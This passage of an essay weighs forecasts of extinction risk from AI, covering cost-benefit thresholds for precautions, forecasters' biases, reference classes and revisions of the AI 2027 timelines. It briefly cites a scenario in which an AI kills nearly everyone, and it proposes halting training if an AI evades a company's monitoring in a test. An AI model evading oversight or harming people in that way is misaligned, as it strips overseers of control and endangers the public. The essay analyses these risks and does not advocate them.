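Defenders of forecasting reply that every policy implies some view of the odds. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs 100. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1%. If the precaution works only one time in ten, the chance has to be above 10%. In general, a precaution that costs *C*, and has a probability *e* of preventing a loss *L*, pays when the risk *p* satisfies

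*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

A government that judges policies by cost and benefit and rejects the fully effective precaution is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if no official says so.

Deciding whether to buy a precaution requires only a judgement about whether the risk is high enough to justify it. Someone who thinks the risk is between 2% and 30% can buy the fully effective precaution without narrowing that range, but can't yet decide about the one that works one time in ten. Finding out whether a precaution works may therefore be more useful than continuing to argue about p(doom).

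Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments sometimes refuse on principle to act on probabilities. Courts, for example, don't imprison people for crimes they will probably commit. That is a good reason for caution about restricting developers, but people who never agreed to bear the risk of AI can also object on principle.

Aryeh Englander raised a harder objection when the essay was discussed on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked what justifies confidence in that claim if the risk is so hard to estimate. There may be good reasons to think that restrictions would backfire, but the unreliability of the forecasts isn't one of them.

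Another reader noticed that a single p(doom) leaves unclear what people are expected to do to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were sure a mission could deflect it, they could correctly put the risk near zero, but that would be an absurd reason to cancel the mission. Likewise, someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% may be assuming that governments will impose strict rules, in which case the estimate is a poor argument against those rules.

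Very large stakes can also make a doubtful precaution look compelling. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports another mathematician's view that mathematicians should work on AI safety even if it cuts the risk by only 0.1%, because that would save over eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can measure a change that small, and a badly chosen project might raise the risk by as much. Calculations that justify violence for the sake of a utopia have the same weakness, but it matters much more there because acting on them kills people, while a mathematician who is wrong about AI safety wastes a few years of work.

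### Who has a reason to exaggerate?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of catastrophe are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to forecast it. Among AI safety researchers, stating a high p(doom) can also be a way to show commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk too, but leave those reasons out because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a political argument, but it's not a good way to estimate the risk.

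Financial interests mostly encourage optimism, since an engineer who owns shares in an AI company would like to believe that its products will be both powerful and safe. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that many promises about AI have no empirical proof, even though the field attracts a large share of investment. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) adds that national security motivates some people in the debate, who may exaggerate what a rival could do with AI.

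Some critics think alarm is profitable too. The technology writer Paris Marx calls apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products sound more powerful and their ordinary harms less important. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes this but presumes that the safety researchers are sincere. Critics used Anthropic's warnings against the company the day before its shares began trading, so the warnings weren't purely good publicity, though investors still bought the shares.

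Forecasters can also benefit from attention even when they are wrong. Harford gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who heavily advertised his successes although his methods worked poorly. A promise to cure most diseases within a decade can attract as much attention as a warning of extinction.

People may avoid alarming conclusions because of what they would then have to do. Gowers admits he resisted thinking about AI risk because he feared it would give him new moral responsibilities. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because someone told him he couldn't read it without becoming a vegetarian. Wishful thinking is another temptation. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's later work, suggests that people like Narayanan and Kapoor's view mainly because they want it to be true, and its writer admits to wanting that too.

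#### When a story is too good

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations. Their estimates were higher than those of a second group, who were asked only about a break in relations.

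*AI 2027*, a very detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes an ending in which an AI cures most diseases, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker (2026) quotes this passage at the start of his sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, under the heading "Really? Really?". He also notes that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

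Eli Lifland, another co-author, agrees that each specific detail is unlikely. In the AXRP interview *50* (2026), he recalls giving the AI's goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. If four independent details each had a 20% chance, the chance of all four would be 0.16%. That is a good reason not to expect this particular ending, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, because there could be hundreds of other routes to it. Similarly, the world could become much healthier without following Amodei's account of a compressed century.

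### Do sceptics just need to read more?

Another explanation for the disagreement is that many sceptics don't know the arguments for AI risk. In Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 41% of experts less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those familiar with it. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

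Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts see AI as a tool that people control, while others think future systems will be more like a new species with drives of its own. The first group generally wanted human-level AI sooner. But 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many sceptics don't dismiss the subject.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The correlation between knowing about it and believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and at most about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, mostly from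 the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

Field also gave participants one of four short readings, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article. None clearly changed their opinions. A single passage is a weak test, but a good introduction should have had some effect if ignorance were the main reason for scepticism. The safety researchers also had gaps in their knowledge, as they knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

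### What is AI most like?

Field's two clusters suggest different reference classes. Someone who sees AI as a tool will compare it with earlier technologies, and someone who sees it as an agent may compare it with a new species.

| Compared with | What happened before | Share that led to extinction | How AI might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Some did great harm, but none ended humanity | 0% | It could make plans of its own |
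| The arrival of humans, as a more capable species | Every other human species died out, but fewer than 2% of mammal species have since 1500 | Under 2% or 100% | People design it and can decide not to build it |
| Revolutions | At most one in five revolutionary leaders began a genocide or politicide | 0% | It might not need human followers |
| Predictions of apocalypse | The world is still here | 0% | This prediction concerns a new cause |

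Estimates of extinction risk based on other species differ greatly depending on whether humanity is more like the Neanderthals or the average mammal. There is no recorded case of a technology ending humanity or of a correct prediction that everyone would die, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because no one could have survived to record either.

In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) places today's warnings in a tradition that includes Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and the computer models behind *The Limits to Growth*. He thinks charts and simulations make such forecasts look more objective than they are. Ehrlich was wrong, but *The Limits to Growth* is a less clear failure because its main scenario put the collapse well into the twenty-first century. Warnings also sometimes lead people to prevent a disaster,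 as happened when they stopped using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

There is no special reason to treat any one reference class as the correct one. AI resembles earlier technologies because companies make and sell it, and it resembles a species if it pursues goals and competes for resources. To choose between them, people have to decide which resemblance matters for survival, and that is most of what they already disagree about.

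Averaging across reference classes still requires a judgment about how much weight to give each one, and historical data can't determine that. Suppose someone gives AI a 0.1% chance of causing extinction if it is like earlier technologies and a 50% chance if it is like a dominant species. The overall risk is about 5% if they are 90% confident in the first comparison, and about 15% if they are 70% confident.

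### Do forecasters learn from their mistakes?

Forecasts of AI progress provide a better test than forecasts of extinction, because people can compare them with what happened. The AI Futures Project has published its reasons and revised its dates several times. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75% with more data.

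In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates for when an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because new models could finish longer programming tasks than the forecasters had expected. By August, their dates had moved only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

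The November revision was much larger. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%. All of them now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI systems in 2027 that it would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers.

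They are clearly responding to evidence, and they openly discuss why their model failed. It is less certain whether they are getting better at forecasting. When an event happens that a model gave a 4% chance, people should doubt the model, although such events sometimes happen. The new forecast could also be an overreaction, since it relies heavily on METR's estimate, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

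Evidence has sometimes pointed the other way. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, but by August found it only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Anthropic's AGI prediction can also be checked soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before the November revision, forecast that the prediction would be clearly wrong by mid-2027.

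Even perfect forecasts of AI's abilities wouldn't validate anyone's p(doom), because surviving advanced AI also depends on how society responds. Kokotajlo, for example, wrote an essay in 2021 predicting AI's development up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a later guide on AI as Normal Technology, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he was broadly wrong about the effects on society, which he conceded.

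Better forecasts of AI timelines can still change a sensible estimate of the risk. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. If they become 70% sure of fast progress instead of 30%, their overall estimate should rise from 4.4% to 7.6%, even though they have learned nothing about whether the 10% and 2% figures are right.

### How to decide without an agreed number

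One approach is to take a range of probabilities and look for a policy that does fairly well across all of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does the first part by working through several scenarios instead of choosing between experts' guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit many estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better defences against cyberattacks would probably qualify, because they would help protect hospitals from criminals even if AI never escapes control.

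The table uses invented numbers to show how this works when a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units. Modest precautions cost 0.5 units and prevent 30% of catastrophes, while a halt costs 5 units and prevents 80%. Each figure in the table is the policy's cost plus the remaining expected loss.

| Policy | Risk 0.1% | Risk 5% | Risk 10% | Risk 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
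| Modest precautions | 0.6 | 4 | 7.5 | 21.5 |
| Halt | 5.0 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

If the risk is at most 10%, modest precautions are a robust choice because they are at most about 0.5 worse than the best policy. If the risk might be 30%, they could be 10.5 worse, while a halt is at most about 5 worse. So people who disagree about the exact risk can agree on a policy only if they roughly agree on which probabilities to take seriously. Englander similarly said that policies should also help if the risk is high.

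Governments can also favor steps they can reverse, such as a licensing law with an expiry date. This leaves time to learn, but ending a delay doesn't help patients who died during it.

Finally, people can agree in advance on what evidence would lead to which action. A sceptic and a pessimist might both accept that a company should stop training larger models if an AI evades the company's monitoring in a test, since the sceptic doesn't expect that to happen. This works best when the evidence is easy to recognise. If the agreed trigger had been AI doubling the speed of research, each side could have claimed to be right, because METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times. The company also shouldn't be the only one able to change the trigger, because it will be under the most pressure to do so when it is close to reaching it.
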